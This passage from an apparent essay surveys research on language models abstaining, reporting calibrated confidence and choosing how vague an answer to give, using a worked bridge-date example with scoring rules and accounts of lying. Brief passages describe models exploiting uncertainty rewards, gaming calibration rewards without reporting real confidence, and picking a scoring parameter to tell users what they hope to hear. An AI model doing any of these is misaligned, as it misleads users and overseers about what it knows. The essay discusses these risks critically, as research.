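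The remedy was to stop dividing by the standard deviation and to gradually shrink the rewards at high thresholds so that huge penalties did not dominate training. As the threshold in the question rose from 10% to 90%, the resulting model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. Users can therefore adjust how cautious the model is, but its accuracy at the 90% threshold is still about 9 percentage points too low.

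A smaller experiment by Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), reported in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had less success. It also left out the division, but raising the threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the model answered by only about 2 percentage points. The share fell by just as much in a version whose reward ignored the stated threshold. The model was trained on 504 questions, compared with 30,000 for He and colleagues, which may explain much of the difference in results.

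### Leaving the decision to something else

It is hard to tell whether a model has learned when to abstain or only to abstain more often. A model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy may be no better at recognising its mistakes than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares two methods at the same answer rate. TruthRL trains a model with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. The other method involves no further training and withholds the model's answer when repeated attempts disagree in meaning.

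On average across nine combinations of models and tests, about 84% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the untrained model would have got wrong, compared with 85% for the method without training. TruthRL still made fewer errors, but only because training had improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues concluded that developers could train for accuracy alone and use a separate estimate of confidence to decide which answers to show. At equal answer rates, this approach's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons. Its error rate was 9.4 points lower than that of *UCPO* (2026), a method designed to prevent models from being overconfident or exploiting rewards for uncertainty.

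Separating the two jobs also lets a developer change the threshold without retraining. TruthRL's answer rate hardly changed when Zhang et al. retrained it with different rewards for abstaining. Results from He et al. show that a single trained model can be adjustable, but neither study tested the other's method.

Terven and colleagues also got their clearest gains from a separate component trained to predict whether an answer was right. Compared with a filter based on the original model's own assessment, it raised the share of TriviaQA questions answered from 20.2% to 30.9% and cut the error rate among those answers from 23.0% to 14.5%. But on NQ-Open, which it had not been trained on, 43% of the answers it released were wrong, and at the penalties in use, the system would have scored higher by never answering.

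Developers can also change a model's behaviour without training it. Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, told models in the prompt that a right answer scored 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only above 70% confidence. They also asked the models to state their confidence and listed principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. Whenever a model abstained, they asked for its best guess, to see what answer the abstention had prevented.

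With these instructions, GPT-5 mini answered 56% of questions about little-known subjects instead of 97%, and the error rate among its answers fell from 53% to 36%. Judging by its later guesses, it declined 64% of the questions it would have got wrong and 19% of those it would have got right. Simply telling it to say "I don't know" when uncertain reduced the error rate to 22%, but made it withhold more than half of its right answers. The same instruction led Llama 3 8B to answer only 0.2% of questions. Ranking answers by stated confidence and showing the top 56% worked slightly better than Zong and colleagues' full method for GPT-5 mini, but worse for the other two models.

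### Whether stated confidence reflects anything inside the model

A model might state low confidence or abstain only because a question resembles others that called for caution. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models also abstain because they have low confidence in their answer. They had models answer 1,000 four-option questions and measured the probability each model gave to its chosen option, then repeated the questions with an option to abstain. For GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the earlier probability predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or subject matter did. The model tended to abstain when its confidence was below about 77%.

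To test for cause and effect, Kumaran and colleagues compared the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 27B on questions where its confidence was high and where it was low. They then added the difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model responded to new questions. The model declined to answer 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. This is good evidence that an internal signal of confidence helps control whether the model answers.

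The confidence that models stated in words correlated only weakly with their measured probabilities, at about 0.3 to 0.4, and was worse than those probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones. Yet it helped to predict abstention even after Kumaran and colleagues controlled for the probabilities. So stated confidence seems to reflect some, but not all, of the information the model has.

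An honest report of that signal may still be a poor guide to the truth. In Gemma, even a direct reading of the model's internal activity ranked a right answer above a wrong one only 59% of the time, little better than chance. The models also applied confidence thresholds badly. When GPT-4o was instructed to answer only above 46% confidence, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence.

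Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, found a related problem with questions that have no answer, or whose answer is missing from the supplied text. In ten small models, internal activity distinguished these questions from answerable ones fairly well, but the models still leaned towards answering 27% of them. The push to answer built up in earlier layers, and later layers that favoured abstaining were often too weak to reverse it. A small program that read the activity of the parts involved chose correctly between answering and abstaining 12 percentage points more often than the models did. Better training could therefore improve this choice without teaching a model new facts, at least for this kind of question.

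The training rewards described above compare a stated confidence only with how often the model is right, not with this internal activity. A model could earn a high reward by learning that it usually gets questions about minor politicians wrong and saying "20%" whenever it is asked one. That would help a reader decide how far to trust an answer, but it would not show that the model was reporting its own confidence, as honesty requires.

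### Answers that are nearly right

Apart from Band and colleagues' paragraphs and Wu and colleagues' step-by-step solutions, these experiments mostly use short questions with one checkable answer. They show that training can improve a model's confidence reports on such questions, but say little about how it should handle a partly correct explanation. Even the checking can be unreliable. Terven and colleagues reviewed 150 replies and found 40 correct answers that their automatic grader had marked wrong because the wording differed from the reference. (The sample was not representative, so this doesn't give the grader's overall error rate.)

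Like most tests, the rewards also give no credit for a near miss and usually none for a correct but vaguer answer. A model that is sure of the decade but not the year therefore has to name a year with low confidence or abstain.

Giving partial credit would not be a simple repair, because the reward would favour safe, roughly right answers over bolder ones that are closer to the truth on average. Suppose *c* in Damani and colleagues' formula could take any value from 0 to 1 according to how close the answer was, and the model had to predict its credit. The model would still do best by stating the credit it expected, but its expected reward would then be the average credit minus the variance, so less predictable credit would lower the reward. An answer certain to earn half credit would be worth 0.5, while one with a 60% chance of full credit and a 40% chance of none would be worth only 0.36,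 despite its higher average. Giving closeness more weight in the formula would weaken the preference for safe answers but not remove it.

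## One question answered by every rule

Suppose someone asks an AI model when a bridge opened. One good source gives 1880 and another, equally good, gives 1890. The model's credence is 0.45 for each of those years and 0.10 for 1885, and it has ruled out every other year. The model should give one of six replies, depending on the rule it follows.

### The arithmetic

The table shows how the possible answers score under several rules, with the best score in each column in bold. It omits "1890", which scores the same as "1880", and "1885 or 1890", which scores the same as "1880 or 1885". The last column is for a test that gives 1 point for any true answer, however vague, and deducts 3 points for a wrong one, which sets a confidence threshold of 0.75.

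| Answer | Probability | Levi, *q* = 1 | Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 2 | Dorst and Mandelkern, J = 10 | Expected distance in years | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "1880" | 0.45 | 0.12 | 0.71 | **2.09** | 5.0 | −1.2 |
| "1885" | 0.10 | −0.23 | 0.16 | 0.46 | **4.5** | −2.6 |
| "1880 or 1890" | 0.90 | **0.23** | **1.13** | 1.94 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| "1880 or 1885" | 0.55 | −0.12 | 0.69 | 1.18 | 4.75 | −0.8 |
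| "one of the three" | **1.00** | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.83 | **1.0** |

The empty answer wins if only probability counts, while any single year wins if only specificity counts, since each year rules out the other two. If content is 1 minus probability, "1885" scores highest of these answers, at 0.90, and a year the model has already ruled out would score higher.

Under Levi's rule, "1880 or 1890" is worth 0.90 − 0.67 = 0.23 when *q* is 1. The cut-off here is *q*/3, so the rule excludes 1885 once *q* is above 0.3, but it leaves both 1880 and 1890 open even for the boldest speaker, whose *q* is 1.

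Dorst and Mandelkern score an answer by multiplying its probability by J raised to the power of the fraction of possible answers it excludes. The empty answer is best until J reaches about 1.37, and "1880 or 1890" is best from there to 8. Going from that pair to a single year halves the probability and multiplies the other factor by the cube root of J, so the changes cancel when J is 8. Above 8, "1880" and "1890" tie for best. Skipper's version gives the same sequence but switches to a single year at about 2.7.

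Expected truthlikeness, measured by average distance, is highest for "1885". Its expected error is 0.45 × 5 + 0.45 × 5 = 4.5 years, compared with 0.10 × 5 + 0.45 × 10 = 5.0 years for "1880". A vague answer's expected error is the average of the expected errors for the years it includes, so it is never lower than that of the best single year. Averaging therefore always allows a single precise answer, however unsure the speaker is. Here it also ranks "1880 or 1890" below the empty answer.

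Niiniluoto's measure gives a different result. When its two parts are weighted equally and scaled by the largest possible distance (10 years) and the largest possible total (15 years), "1880 or 1890" has a slightly better expected score than "1885" (0.36 versus 0.38, where lower is better).

A proper score requires the model to report all three credences. If an evaluator uses the ranked probability score, with one "by this year" statement for each year, the model's actual credences have an expected penalty of about 2.5, compared with 4.5 for certainty in 1885 and 5.0 for certainty in 1880. So even under a proper score that gives credit for near misses, an honest report has a lower expected penalty than certainty in the middle year.

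Under the threshold, naming 1880 has an expected score of 0.45 − 0.55 × 3 = −1.2, so the model should stay silent if the test accepts only single years. If the test accepts pairs, "1880 or 1890" has an expected score of 0.90 − 0.10 × 3 = 0.6. But if every true answer gets full marks, an empty answer scores even higher because it is certain to be true. The designers therefore have to give vague answers less credit, and the pair still scores higher than silence as long as a correct pair earns more than a third of a point.

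| Rule | Best answer | Credence that it is true |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | "one of the three" | 1.00 |
| Highest specificity | any single year | 0.10 or 0.45 |
| Levi, *q* = 1 | "1880 or 1890" | 0.90 |
| Dorst and Mandelkern, J between 1.37 and 8 | "1880 or 1890" | 0.90 |
| Dorst and Mandelkern, J above 8 | "1880" or "1890", chosen arbitrarily | 0.45 |
| Expected truthlikeness, average distance | "1885" | 0.10 |
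| Expected truthlikeness, Niiniluoto's measure | "1880 or 1890", narrowly | 0.90 |
| Proper score | "45% for 1880, 10% for 1885, 45% for 1890" | – |
| Threshold of 0.75, single years only | "I don't know" | – |
| Threshold of 0.75, pairs accepted, no credit for the empty answer | "1880 or 1890" | 0.90 |

### Why the answers differ

The rules give different answers partly because not all of them count near misses. Suppose the unlikely third year were 1910 instead of 1885, with the same credences. Levi's rule, Dorst and Mandelkern's formula and the threshold would give the same answers as before, because none of them uses the distance between years. But the expected error would now be 6.5 years for 1890, 7.5 for 1880 and 22.5 for 1910, so 1890 would have the smallest.

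Whether distance from the truth should matter depends on why the person is asking. An engineer estimating how far the ironwork has corroded can tolerate an error of five years, and the answer 1885 cannot be off by more than that. A historian who wants newspaper reports of the opening needs the exact year, so 1885 is the worst of the three answers, because it leads to the wrong volume nine times out of ten.

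How much the rules disagree also depends on whether the question allows a vague answer. If a form accepts only one year, the pair and the empty answer are ruled out, and much of the disagreement disappears. Probability, Levi's formula and Dorst and Mandelkern's formula then all favour 1880 and 1890 equally. The exceptions are expected truthlikeness, which favours 1885, and the threshold, which leaves the form blank. A model that has to choose between 1880 and 1890 may as well pick at random, and someone who sees only the result won't know that the other year was just as likely.

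Changing the wording of the question can turn a bad vague answer into a good one. No value of J makes "1880 or 1885" the best answer to "Which year?", because it leaves out the more likely 1890. But if the question is "Which decade?", those two years together are "the 1880s", and Levi's boldest speaker would give that answer because it has a credence of 0.55, against 0.45 for the 1890s.

The remaining disagreement is about how heavily to penalize errors relative to saying less. The 75% threshold assumes no penalty for silence. Lei and colleagues also deduct 2 points for refusing a question that has an answer, which lowers the threshold to 25% if the penalty for errors stays at 3 points. If the test accepts only single years, the model should now say "1880", because it would lose 1.2 points on average by answering and 2 points by refusing.

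All these rules take the model's credences as fixed, but the model could also change them by looking for a third source. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theorem, named after Frank Ramsey and I. J. Good, that free evidence never lowers the expected value of a decision. Real searches take time and money, so the penalty for error also affects how long a model should search. Under the threshold of 0.75, a search certain to find the year would be worth 1 point to a model that would otherwise stay silent. With the 2-point penalty for refusal, it would be worth 2.2 points, because the model would otherwise expect to lose 1.2.

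### "1885" as an estimate and as an assertion

The year 1885 is a sound estimate. It is both the mean and the median of the model's credences, so it minimizes both expected squared error and expected absolute error. The mean and median agree because the example is symmetric. If the third year were 1910, the median would be 1890 and the mean 1887.5.

Asking for the "best estimate" is therefore ambiguous. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulates 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price to show how much this can matter. A statistician who knew how the simulation produced the prices forecast the true mean each day. An optimist always said 5, and a pessimist always said 0.05. The statistician had the lowest squared error, and the optimist had the lowest error relative to the forecast. The pessimist did slightly better than the statistician on absolute error (0.96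 against 0.97) because that score rewards forecasting the median, which was less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that whoever asks for a forecast should either disclose the scoring rule in advance or name the quantity wanted, such as the mean.

The Italian probability theorist Bruno de Finetti used a separate word, "prevision", for an estimate of this kind. According to Gilio's mailing-list message *Question about the word "gamble"*, your prevision of a quantity is the price at which you would buy or sell a payment equal to whatever it turns out to be. Unlike a prediction, which names the value you think will occur, a prevision need not be a possible value. If the model divided its credence equally between 1880 and 1890, its prevision would still be 1885, although it would be certain that the bridge did not open then. An answer can likewise have high expected truthlikeness even when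 the speaker knows it is false.

This is why a speaker should not simply assert whatever has the highest expected truthlikeness. The model would be asserting "The bridge opened in 1885" while 90% confident that it is false. It would also be leaving out its most useful information, which is that good sources support two other years.

Two philosophical accounts of lying support this verdict for different reasons. Marsili, in *Immoral lies and partial beliefs*, defines a lie as an assertion that the speaker considers more likely false than true. On this definition, a flat "1885" is clearly a lie, a flat "1880", with a credence of 0.45, is barely one, and "1880 or 1890" is not a lie. Marsili accepts that intuitions are less clear near 50%, and holds that a lie breaches sincerity more seriously the more confident the speaker is that the statement is false.

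Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, holds that a speaker lies only if they expect a trusting listener's credence in the asserted statement to become less accurate. Suppose the user initially thinks the three years are equally likely, and raises their credence in whatever the model asserts to 0.8. The table gives the Brier penalty the model should expect for that credence before and after the assertion.

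| Assertion | Model's credence | Expected penalty before | Expected penalty after |
|---|---|---|---|
| "1885" | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.58 |
| "1880" | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| "1880 or 1885" | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| "1880 or 1890" | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.10 |

Only "1880 or 1890" leaves the user better off. "1885" does the most damage, although it reduces the expected error in years for a user who would otherwise have relied on 1880. Krauss counts only accuracy about the asserted statement, which seems right because the speaker vouched for that statement.

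The accounts disagree about whether "1880 or 1885" is a lie. The model assigns it a probability above one half, so for Marsili it isn't a lie, but it meets Krauss's condition because the user would become too confident of it. Marsili objects that Krauss's condition misses some lies. If you deny something to a person who is already certain of it, you may expect to do no damage, but you are still lying. It seems sensible to apply both tests to an AI system, because a system can mislead people without lying.

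The model can give a useful number and still be honest by saying, "My best single estimate is 1885, though the sources give either 1880 or 1890." This is honest because it presents 1885 as an estimate and also reports the evidence. The engineer gets a number to use, and the historian learns which two years to search.

Many people will take "best estimate" to mean the most likely year, so a clearer wording is "The sources give 1880 or 1890; if you need one figure with a small error, use 1885." Someone may still copy only the number. If the model is filling in a database field called "year opened", 1885 will look like a recorded fact to later readers, so the model should leave the field blank or mark the figure as an estimate.

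### Who should set the price of error

The model's credences don't fix Levi's *q*, Dorst and Mandelkern's J or the confidence threshold, so somebody has to choose them.

The user is the obvious person to decide how confident the system must be before it answers, because the user usually knows how much harm a mistake would do. A quiz team loses nothing by guessing 1880 with a 45% chance of being right, but a council about to carve the year in stone should not accept those odds. In their experiment, Terven and colleagues sent the system a requested confidence threshold with each question.

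Few people would know what number to request, and even experts can get it wrong. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) points out that the 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues paired a threshold of 75% with a penalty of 2 points, when the correct penalty is 3. A model that was 70% confident would have received contradictory instructions, because the stated threshold required it to abstain, but the 2-point penalty gave answering a positive expected score (0.70 − 0.60 = 0.1).

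Models may also fail to take the penalty for errors into account. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) tested a range of models on three sets of questions of varying difficulty and increased the penalty for errors. The models kept answering almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that they should have declined most of them. Their decisions were close to optimal for penalties of up to 5 points but much worse at 10 points and above.

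*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) also found that leading models mostly failed to adjust to penalties stated in the prompt. Training models with different penalties did make them more or less cautious, and models that each specialized in one penalty did better than a single model meant to adapt to any. He and colleagues have since trained a model that adjusts to the stated threshold, though not fully. Until such training works reliably, a developer could offer a cautious model and a bold one and let the user choose, which is also easier for the user than choosing a number.

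Most users will state no preference, so the developer has to choose a default. Developers can measure how often their models are wrong at each setting, which users can't do. *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024) proposes a procedure based on how banks manage the risks of their statistical models. It starts by identifying the risks of the application, the tolerance of the people it affects, and the risk appetite of the business that owns it. The business's risk appetite is a poor guide when other people bear the consequences. A company may lose more customers through "I don't know" than through errors that nobody notices, so its appetite for risk could be much greater than its users'.

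The penalty for not answering raises a similar problem. Lei and colleagues justify penalizing needless refusals by imagining a limited budget for helping the users the model turns away. By this reasoning, an organization with a small support team should penalize refusals more heavily, which lowers the confidence its model needs before answering. That makes sense for the organization, but its users would get more wrong answers because it had hired fewer people, and it should at least tell them so.

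A regulator could limit this conflict of interest, but would be badly placed to set a threshold for every question. A rule strict enough for stating when a bridge was built in a safety inspection would make the model useless for a quiz. It seems more reasonable for a regulator to set minimum thresholds in a few fields, such as drug doses, where errors can injure people who have no way to check the answer. Developers could choose and publish the defaults elsewhere, and users could ask for more caution anywhere, or for less where no minimum applies.

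### Choosing the price to please

It would be dangerous to let the model choose J for each question. Dorst and Mandelkern prove that however many possible answers a speaker wants to leave open, some value of J makes a guess of that size the best one. A model could therefore decide what to say first and then find a J to justify it. If a town hoped to celebrate the bridge's 150th anniversary in 2030, the model could say "1880" and cite a J of 9. It could tell a rival group planning for 2040 "1890" and cite the same J, because the two years tie.

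Dorst and Mandelkern describe how people guess, and they regard J as very flexible, even from one question to the next. They suggest people tend to choose a J that makes one guess stand out from the others. In the bridge example, this favours "1880 or 1890", which has its largest lead when J is about 3.3, where it scores 1.34 times as high as the next-best answer. The empty answer never leads by more than a factor of 1.11, and no single year has the highest score alone at any J. But this describes human guessers, and training that rewards approval could easily teach a model a different tendency.

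Epistemic utilities were supposed to exclude such influences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, discussing Hempel's work, that wanting a hypothesis to be true does not make accepting it any more valuable as knowledge. The same applies when the user wants it to be true. The user's hopes about the answer are not a good reason to change how heavily an error counts, though the user's purpose is, since a council carving a date in stone has more to lose from a mistake than a quiz team.

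A developer can test for this by asking the same question on behalf of people with the same purpose and opposite hopes. If the anniversary committee for 2030 hears "1880" and the one for 2040 hears "1890", something other than the evidence is affecting the answer. Fixing J in advance would not prevent this, because at any J above 8 the formula lets the model break the tie in favor of the year the user prefers. Requiring the model to be more than 50% confident before it states a year flatly would prevent it. Neither year qualifies, so both committees would hear "1880 or 1890".
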